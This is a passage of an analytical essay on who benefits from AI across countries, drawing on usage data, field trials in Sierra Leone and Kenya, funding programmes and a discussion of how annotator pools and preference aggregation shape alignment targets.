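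For example, Claude estimated that modifying a piece of software takes a person 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. Fan and Nguyen then scaled up from Claude to all AI products, assuming that Claude has a quarter of the professional market. The total for 86 countries was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. Other assumptions about Claude's traffic and market share gave totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

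High-income countries received 96% of the value. Part of that is built into the method, because an hour saved for a teacher who earns $40 counts 20 times as much as an hour saved for one who earns $2. Comparing the value with each group's GDP largely removes this effect, and the gap is still enormous:

| Country group | Value of time saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | 0.6% |
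| Low-income | 0.1% |

These shares depend on the assumption that use of other AI products is distributed across countries in the same way as use of Claude. If ChatGPT has spread more evenly, the true gap is smaller. The calculation also leaves out China, where Anthropic does not operate. This makes the high-income share look larger, because China is a middle-income country with a great deal of AI use.

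Fan and Nguyen also measured who gains within each country. Their index is 0 if time savings are proportional to employment across occupations and approaches 1 as the savings concentrate in the best-paid ones. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5% of workers. They conclude that in developing countries nearly all the gains go to a small professional class.

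That conclusion is probably too strong. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds any task with too few conversations in a country, so only the most common tasks remain in the data for countries with few Claude users. In 20 of the 81 countries with complete records, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group. Some of the concentration in Tanzania may therefore come from the privacy rule. The method also assigns each conversation to an occupation. Helping students with coursework counts as an education task that saves 2.52 hours, so the index could count a Tanzanian teenager's homework as a gain for teachers.

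The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell faster where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen attribute this to the laws, textbooks and business documents that such countries add to models' training data, but they did not test that explanation. The effect is tiny, at 0.004 per quarter. Over a year it would come to less than 0.02, while the United States and Tanzania are 0.49 apart.

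### What users say they want

Usage records can't show what people would ask for if AI could do more. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. For Anthropic's report on the results, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories.

The most common wish was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI (18.8%). This was popular nearly everywhere, while other wishes varied more by region. Starting a business mattered most in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where people described AI as a way around a lack of capital and staff. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said that AI took 30 seconds to find a payment platform that works there, and that the search would otherwise have taken a month. Learning was the main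 wish of 13% of people in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in North America and Oceania were more likely to want help with the logistics of daily life.

These differences are modest. Even in South Asia, 87% of people named something other than learning, and one general-purpose assistant could help with most of the wishes on the list. The interviews therefore offer some support for spillover, at least among people who already use Claude.

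The survey leaves out people who don't use AI, whose reasons for not using it would be better evidence of neglect. The sample also leans towards rich countries, with about 23,000 people from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe but only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. Central Asia had the highest figure for learning, 14%, but so few participants that Anthropic's count, given in thousands, rounds to zero. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of people had no concerns about AI, roughly double the rate in North America. This could mean that AI serves people there well, or that only enthusiasts have signed up so far.

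### AlphaFold and free scientific tools

Scientific software provides a test of spillover beyond chatbots. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. It works on the proteins of malaria parasites as well as those of humans, and anyone can look up its predictions in a free database. By late 2025, the company counted more than 3 million users in over 190 countries, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries.

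One third is far below those countries' share of the world's population but above their share of health research, which is about a fifth. The comparison is rough because looking up a protein takes much less effort than publishing a paper. The total also includes large research communities in countries such as India and Brazil, so it is weak evidence of how much scientists in Malawi use the database. Even so, a tool that costs nothing and hardly depends on the user's language seems to have spread more evenly than most research does. Turning a prediction into a treatment still requires a laboratory and money for trials.

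### Price, connectivity and research choices

Usage is good evidence of access and demand, since people who keep returning to a chatbot presumably get something out of it, but it is much weaker evidence of welfare. Usage records may count both a student who asks for an explanation and one who copies an answer under schooling, though only the first may learn much. In Anthropic's interviews, 24% of teachers said they had seen signs of people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, presumably among their students.

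Low use is also weak evidence that labs chose the wrong problems. According to Microsoft, 65.7% of people in its South are online, compared with 90.1% in its North. Dividing the number of AI users by the number of people online gives roughly 23% in the South and 31% in the North. The South's rate of use is about three quarters of the North's among people online, but just over half among the whole population, so a large part of the gap is due to a lack of internet access, which a better model can't fix. Price, income and digital skills could account for much of the rest. If use of a chatbot doubled in northern Nigeria after a lab improved the chatbot's Hausa, the cause might be that improvement, cheaper mobile data or a more generous free version.

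Daepp and Slaughter propose separating these causes by treating the release of a better model as a natural experiment. South Korea is a possible case. GPT-5 was much better in Korean than its predecessors, and after its release in August 2025 the share of Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in half a year. But GPT-5 also improved in other ways and came out in many countries at once. A convincing study would compare countries with similar incomes, prices and internet access, where the new model's handling of one country's language improved much more than its handling of another's. Microsoft already has quarterly usage figures for 147 economies, so the main gap is a record of how well each model handled each language at release.

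## Field trials and funding aimed at underserved populations

Randomised trials come closer than usage records to measuring benefit, because researchers randomly choose who gets a tool and compare them with those who don't. Two recent trials tested general models from Google and OpenAI in Sierra Leone and Kenya.

### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the maths classes to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. Gemini ran in a tutoring mode called Guided Learning, which mostly asks questions that lead towards the answer. The other classes had their usual lessons.

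At the end of the trial, classes that used Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others (95% confidence interval: 0.03 to 0.49), roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is so large partly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

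The estimate is also imprecise, because the trial had only 48 classes. The Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 standard deviations behind. Adjusting for starting scores is standard practice, but without that adjustment the estimate is 0.216 and could be due to chance.

Students who were already good at maths gained most. A student one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below it. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08). Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so the small loss may not be real, but there is no sign in the trial that younger students benefited. Surprisingly, weak readers gained about as much as better ones.

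Google's LearnLM team writes that better accuracy, explanations and personalisation won't by themselves help the students who are furthest behind, and that reaching them will take deliberate work on teaching methods. The team therefore doubts that spillover alone will reach everyone, even in a population that gains on average.

The trial combined a chatbot with human support. Teachers had a day of training and planned each lesson, and every school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. Teachers still complained about power cuts and internet failures. Training alone can't explain the result, because teachers in both groups had the same training. But the comparison classes had no equivalent lessons with shared devices, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices, the pair work or the novelty.

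Google had a stake in the results and helped analyse them. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Nobody has yet reported whether the gains lasted.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red warning for a serious one. Clinicians have to read a red warning before they continue, but they can ignore the advice.

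*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

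Those reductions took diagnostic errors from roughly 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from 57% to 50%. By the panel's standard, half of the patients still received flawed treatment when clinicians had AI. That standard was loose, however, since doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Such disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

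The effect on patients was less clear. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A second trial, published in 2026, was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed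 diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After the adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish that patients recovered better with AI.

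It also didn't show that the tool was useless to them. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

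The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. The second trial began in the same network of clinics four days after the first study ended. During the first study, among clinicians who could see the tool's warnings, the share of visits with a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes. If some of those clinicians later joined the comparison group, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

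Kenyan family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly. But they were judging written notes, and clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care patients received. The trial found no clear change in the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs or the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

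A tool like this might be worthwhile because it catches rare problems, a benefit that is hard to measure in a trial of this size. In a case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri said she would have missed an infant's suspected heart defect without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool can also mislead clinicians. Reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 sampled red warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

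### Translation on eBay

An older study comes closer to measuring the value of technology built for a particular group of people. In 2014, eBay introduced its own machine translation system, starting with English and Spanish. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) estimated how much exports on the site increased. Their estimate was 17.5% in the working paper and 10.9% in the journal version.

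MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that eBay had already been translating for Spanish speakers with Bing Translator, Microsoft's general service. The study therefore measured the gain from replacing a general tool with a better one that eBay had built for its own site. This is close to the comparison needed to assess the dispute between steering and spillover.

The result is hard to apply to neglected languages today. Spanish had plenty of text and many paying customers, and machine translation in 2014 was much weaker than current models, leaving more room for improvement. Exports also don't measure welfare. American sellers gained sales and Latin American buyers gained choice, but some local shops may have lost customers.

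### General models and local work

The three studies differ in what people added to the technology and in what they compared it with:

| Study | Technology | Local work | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Standard Gemini app | Teacher training, lesson plans, devices and school monitors | Usual lessons |
| Kenya | GPT-4o with no extra training | Kenyan guidelines, links to patient records and adjusted warnings | Clinicians without the tool |
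| eBay | Translator built for the site | Not applicable | Bing Translator |

Neither African trial needed a new model or a large local dataset, which is good evidence that the models' abilities carried over to these settings. One teacher in Sierra Leone described Gemini explaining the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language. But schools and clinics in both countries largely work in English, so the trials provide little evidence about how well AI works for people who need it in Krio or Swahili.

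Making the Kenyan tool useful took considerable effort. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017. Clinicians using an earlier version of AI Consult had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. Its staff wrote instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics didn't offer, and cut the average wait for a reply to under three seconds.

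Many clinicians still ignored the tool's warnings. In the first month of the study by Korom and colleagues, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and showed them how often they left serious warnings unresolved compared with their peers. In the following weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. In the later trial, clinicians had no extra incentive to use the tool, and they fully followed only 19.5% of the red warnings that reviewers examined.

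OpenAI calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap". Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, argue that closing this gap has become more important than improving models. If they are right, labs' choice of research problems may matter less to Kenyan patients than whether somebody pays for record systems, training and coaching. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it shifts responsibility away from the model. The two trials can't test the conclusion, since neither compared a general model with one developed for the local population. A trial with three groups (no AI, a general model and an adapted one) could measure both the spillover from general work and the extra gain from targeted work.

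Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of running the model at four cents per patient, so it would cost Penda about $16,000 a year for its 400,000 annual visits. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost. That comparison leaves out staff and software, which probably cost much more. For a clinic without electronic records, the price of the model is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

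### Pledges and results

The largest recent attempt to change which populations AI developers serve began on 21 September 2026, when 60 organisations announced that they would work together on neglected languages. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, local groups such as Masakhane and India's AI4Bharat, and several government bodies.

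The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a goal for an estimated 3.4 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. Its signatories plan to build open language data, develop benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy and consent. They argue that technology is no longer the barrier and that the remaining step is deciding to do the work. They also acknowledge that people need electricity, internet access and cheap devices.

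The coalition's joint statement is a pledge that doesn't yet commit any company to a sum of money, a number of languages or a minimum level of accuracy. The members have given themselves a year to decide how to govern the coalition. Without a minimum standard, they could count people as served because their language is on a model's list of supported languages, even if the model gives them poor medical advice. The planned benchmarks could prevent that if they test useful tasks and the labs publish their scores.

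The goal is also measured in speakers rather than languages, which gives priority to widely spoken languages, as the measure by Blasi and colleagues does when every speaker has equal weight. The coalition could make most of its progress in languages with tens of millions of speakers and do almost nothing for thousands of small ones. This may be a sensible way to help the most people with limited money, but it falls well short of AI that works in every language.

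It will be hard to tell how much the coalition achieves. Many of its members were already working on neglected languages, and commercial models have been improving in some of those languages anyway. If Hausa speakers have a good voice assistant in 2031, the coalition may have caused it, brought it forward by a year or made no difference. The coalition's contribution would be easier to judge if members announced in advance which languages they will each add, and when.

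The Gates Foundation has also committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers, according to the Associated Press's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026). Even if the foundation spent it all in one year, it would equal only about 0.35% of US private investment in AI in 2025. Anthropic alone reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on tasks for training its models.

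The commitment may be more useful than its size relative to total commercial spending suggests, because companies have already built the general models and the foundation doesn't have to pay for them. It can pay for recordings, local tests and staff training, which cost far less and which customers in poor countries can't easily fund. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told the Associated Press that this work would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving now. The results in Kenya partly support him, because GPT-4o improved clinicians' written decisions even though it was already an old model when the trial appeared.

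The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) also suggests that decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits from AI. That deadline is doubtful, because developers can add a language to an existing model later, and the cost of doing so has been falling. But delay still harms people who could have used the tools in the meantime, and early choices about data can persist, as they have in medical imaging.

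Through Project Vaani, Google and the Indian Institute of Science collect and release recordings of people speaking in districts across India. Collecting speech by district can capture dialects that a web search would miss. The project has produced data that other developers can use to build AI systems, but the release of that data doesn't establish that farmers or patients have benefited.

Companies may also have commercial reasons for such projects. A lab that supports speech in more Indian languages can gain customers, and open data can improve its own models. These motives don't make the data less useful to speakers, but they suggest that company philanthropy will favour languages with promising markets. Independent funders may therefore do more good by concentrating on other languages.

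### How funders define the problem

Underserved populations don't necessarily choose how money meant for them is spent. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 2017 to 2025. They came from 23 funders, including governments, foundations, charities and technology companies, and covered about $410 million. Most of the funders were based in the United States, while many of the programmes were for Africa or the whole world.

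The researchers placed the funders' approaches on a spectrum, from starting with AI and looking for problems it could solve to starting with a community's problem and considering AI as one possible tool. Google's AI Impact Challenge, for example, required applicants to use AI and valued projects that could grow. It asked them to identify partners and experts to help carry out the project, a stage by which the main decisions might already have been made. The Mozilla Foundation, by contrast, asked whether AI could help track environmental damage and acknowledged that AI causes some of that damage.

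Many funders encouraged applicants to consult the people they hoped to help, but few gave those people power over a project's aims. Some also favoured applicants who already had technical skills. UNICEF's innovation fund sought profit-making start-ups with a working prototype. The Rockefeller Foundation awarded $5.5 million for work on satellite data and AI in Africa to two research organisations based in the United States. Favouring technical skills can be reasonable, since a team without them may build nothing, but it also means that outsiders often decide what the local problem is.

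Funders can change this while keeping their technical standards. One call for projects using language models required researchers in low- and middle-income countries to lead the work, and gave priority to proposals that would send at least 80% of the money to institutions there. The Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, attracted fewer South African applicants than it expected for a prize on mental health data. For the next round, it gave a research centre in Africa the main role in developing themes and selecting applicants. Wellcome also allowed more time and added a person with experience of mental illness to the selection panel.

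Lin and colleagues read funders' plans but did not follow the projects, so they can't show that these changes led to better results. They also searched in English for public documents, which probably left out many local funders. They favor community involvement because earlier research on technology projects found that ignoring local conditions often led to tools that few people used. Penda's experience in Kenya fits that research, since clinicians' complaints helped it find and fix faults that earlier testing had missed.

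Short funding periods may be a more basic problem. The funding calls that Lin and colleagues examined supported projects for a median of a year and a half, and funders seldom offered money to maintain a system after launch. Penda had spent about eight years building up its electronic records before the trials of AI Consult began.

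## How preferences enter an alignment target

Most projects for underserved populations build on a general model, as Penda did with GPT-4o, so they inherit other people's decisions about what counts as a good answer. A population's preferences could enter the alignment target through the annotators who rate answers, feedback from users, rules that a lab's staff write, or the tests a lab uses to choose between versions of a model. Labs disclose little about who takes part in these steps, and most of the available detail dates from 2022 and 2023.

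### Annotators

OpenAI published some of the earliest figures on who its annotators were. Of the 21 people who rated summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The researchers wrote that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, the annotators should include members of the groups it will affect.

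For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a survey that 19 of them answered. The nationality percentages imply four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including India and Zimbabwe. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree.

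The group was fairly international, but OpenAI's hiring process limited how much of their own views they could bring. The company tested candidates partly on whether they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a flexible cut-off at 75% agreement. So a Bangladeshi who passed made judgments similar to those of OpenAI's staff. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Their influence sometimes countered American assumptions. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to favour answers that didn't assume "football" meant American football.

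For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic hired workers in the United States, did not select them for agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Of 115 general workers, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black and one as Hispanic. When someone asked the resulting model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it cited US law and American public opinion. The researchers thought this was probably because US-based workers had trained it in English. The answer could mislead a user in a country where same-sex marriage is illegal.

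Companies have since become much less open. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Google wrote that it considers gender, age, race and ethnicity for certain data work, but did not say whether this includes preference data. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that "data work platforms" manage the people who choose between answers, but did not describe those people. Journalists have reported that companies outsource much of this work to low- and middle-income countries, but the documents don't acknowledge this.

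This may be partly because people now do less of the rating. Meta wrote that models had generated most of the data for this stage of training Llama 3. If those models learned from earlier annotators, those annotators' preferences could persist in the new data, much as early choices of liver scans have persisted in later medical datasets.

### Feedback from users

Users can influence training by writing prompts or by judging answers. For InstructGPT, customers mainly wrote prompts. According to the counts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote about 80% of the prompts in the reward model's data, and contractors rated the answers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the instructions were identified as English, but the researchers suspected the true figure was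 99% or more. Contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they couldn't read.

A customer's preferences can also differ from those of the people who use its product. A company that builds an app may want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want.

ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce one of these requests and presume that OpenAI will use the choices to train a reward model. Labs have also used votes from people who never agreed to rate a chatbot. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic first trained its early reward models on material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating votes by those sites' users as preferences.

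User feedback could give some influence to people whom a lab would never hire, but it gives more to those who use the product most. If people had supplied feedback in proportion to their use of Claude in 2025, the average working-age person in Singapore would have had about 23 times as much influence as one in Nigeria. People who had stopped using the model because it handled their language badly would have had no influence.

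### Written rules

Rules can protect people who have never used a model, provided the staff who write them consider those people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of who has a say in such rules. The Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says it has also made many changes in response to criticism, feedback forms and organised public consultations. It doesn't break down the contributors by country or language.

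The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. Someone building a health service in Punjab could ask for a more formal tone without training a new model. This makes the staff's preferences less binding than they seem. But defaults still affect the many people who never change them, and the company decides which rules are hard.

Training directly on written rules, as Anthropic does, doesn't necessarily remove annotators' influence. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version in which a model used a list of principles to judge harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness.

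An early version of Anthropic's principles drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the company considered one of the most representative sources of human values it could find. It also encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives, but the effect of such a rule depends on what the model has learned about them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) observes that when a model judges whether a principle applies, it relies on its training text for the meaning of the words. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's ratings.) A population that has written little of that text may therefore have little influence on what "harmful" means in practice, even if the rule mentions that population.

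### Tests used to choose between versions

Labs train more versions of a model than they release, so the people who judge the candidates can also influence the result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers compared answers from different versions, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Anthropic used the same kind of workers for training and testing. This test can identify the version those workers like best, but it can't show whether people elsewhere would prefer a different one.

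The standard can also change between training and testing. OpenAI had its InstructGPT annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The company has since released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for checking whether models follow its written rules. Because the scenarios take those rules as the standard, they can be used to find models that break a rule, but not rules that suit Americans better than Pakistanis.

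### How pooled ratings favour one group

When annotators disagree, the usual training method combines their choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score, or reward, r, and the probability that answer x beats answer y is

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. x wins half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if r(x) is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

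Suppose that group A prefers x to y in 90% of comparisons and group B in only 20%. If A supplies a share s of the comparisons, x wins

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s

of the total. The reward model learns from the pooled choices, without any record of who made them.

| A's share of comparisons | Comparisons that x wins | r(x) − r(y) | Answer favoured for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 79.5% | 1.36 | x |
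| 43% | About 50% | About 0 | Neither |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | y |

The favoured answer switches when group A supplies three sevenths of the comparisons, or about 43%, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. Who is in the annotator pool can therefore matter a great deal to users. If 80% of users belong to group B, users prefer y to x 66% of the time, but a lab that took 85% of its comparisons from group A would still train the model towards x.

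The problem is smaller when the question shows which group the user belongs to. If B's members write in Punjabi and the data include enough comparisons in Punjabi, the reward model can learn to score y higher for those questions. Language doesn't distinguish the groups when B's members write in English, as many people in Africa and Asia have done with chatbots.

Recruiting annotators in proportion to users would fix the example above, but not every case, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not how much the choice matters to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families.

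Suppose that 80% of users are well off and each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But answers that mention it win only 20% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

### Borda counts and Arrow's theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, for any number of answers, standard training on pooled preferences ranks them by Borda count, a rule that some elections use. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to an alternative.

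This is because training raises or lowers each answer's reward until its predicted average win rate matches the recorded one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps rewards from growing without limit. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so ranking answers by reward amounts to ranking them by average wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the result is a better guide to how training tends to behave than to any particular model.

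A Borda count can produce a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order x, y, z, and 40% rank them y, z, x. Answer x wins a majority vote, but y wins a Borda count, which gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every 100 annotators, y gets 140 points and x gets 120.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
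|---|---|---|
| x | 60% against y, 60% against z | 60% |
| y | 40% against x, 100% against z | 70% |
| z | 40% against x, 0% against y | 20% |

Answer y gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer x. That may be a reasonable compromise, since everybody puts y first or second while 40% put x last. But if the lab had left out z, x would have beaten y by 60% to 40%. A lab usually generates the candidate answers with its own model, so it can change which answer wins even if the annotators stay the same.

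Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour x pretend to like z better than y, the average for y falls to 40% and the average for z rises only to 50%, so x wins with 60%. An organised group of users who care about how a chatbot describes their country might try this, but a contractor who has to agree with the lab's researchers to keep a job has little reason to.

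These problems resemble a famous result about voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four conditions:

- The group ranking is consistent, so if x is above y and y is above z, x is above z.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
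- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda count fails the third condition, which is why z could affect the contest between x and y.

Arrow's theorem applies to training only by analogy. It concerns people's complete rankings of a fixed list of options. A reward model gives numerical scores to any answer, including ones nobody has compared, and learns them from scattered choices that may contradict each other. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, therefore uses the theorem as motivation, not as a proof. The theorem's useful lesson is that any way of combining preferences involves a value judgment. This doesn't make every way equally unfair, and a lab can correct a fault such as taking 85% of comparisons from a fifth of the users.

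### What annotators are for

Which annotators a lab should choose depends partly on what it wants from them. Coyne distinguishes between treating annotators as extensions of the designers, as sources of evidence and as authorities. A lab that wants evidence about facts needs different people from one that wants evidence about a community's views.

| Role of annotators | Whom the lab should recruit | How to treat disagreement |
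|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As information about the community |
| Authority | A random, representative group whose decisions the lab agrees to accept | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

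In Coyne's view, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were mainly extensions of its researchers, because the company selected annotators who agreed with the researchers, and the researchers openly described the alignment target as their own preferences. Replacing the annotators with people from other countries would change little if the new ones had to pass the same agreement test, so critics who call the annotators unrepresentative would do better to ask who the designers are.

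Coyne treats Anthropic's early annotators more as sources of evidence than as authorities, because they used their own judgment and the researchers hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". But a crowd drawn from one country is weak evidence about what people in another consider harmful. The examples of annotators as authorities come from research proposals. In one, jury learning, a developer decides which groups' ratings determine the outcome and in what proportions.

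If a lab recruits annotators to represent the public and then dismisses those who disagree with its staff, it learns little about the public. It may also appear to have handed over responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it.

Coyne recommends different annotators for different kinds of question. Experts should judge whether a dose of medicine is correct, and members of a community should judge what their community finds offensive. A company may reasonably set its own style, while a representative group should decide how a model handles political controversies. By this reasoning, a random sample of Punjabi speakers would be good judges of whether a health assistant's warnings sound insulting, but experts should check its drug doses. The approach costs more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh one group's ratings against another's when they conflict.

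### Whether ratings express preferences

Changing the annotators brings in new preferences only if the new annotators' ratings express real preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that ratings always do. In a classic study of public opinion, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot, so their answers depend on the wording. For example, the same treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. Annotators may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, so that one rewards information and another rewards emotional support.

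Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. The results depended heavily on whose ratings they kept. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

It is less clear that the remaining ratings were better. Consistency is a sign of a real preference, but people may also answer inconsistently because they are working in a second language or are new to the task. If so, a lab that filtered them out could lose people from groups it already had too few of. Consistency checks also can't detect someone who consistently uses a different meaning of "helpful", as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

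They accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They doubt this most for political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value, where populations are also most likely to differ. On those subjects, a lab's instructions and wording might influence the target more than its annotators' nationality does.

### Whose preferences should count

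Some people favour one shared standard for all users. OpenAI argues that published rules let people tell a fault from a deliberate choice and give them something definite to criticise. A standard set by the company also makes clear who is responsible for it.

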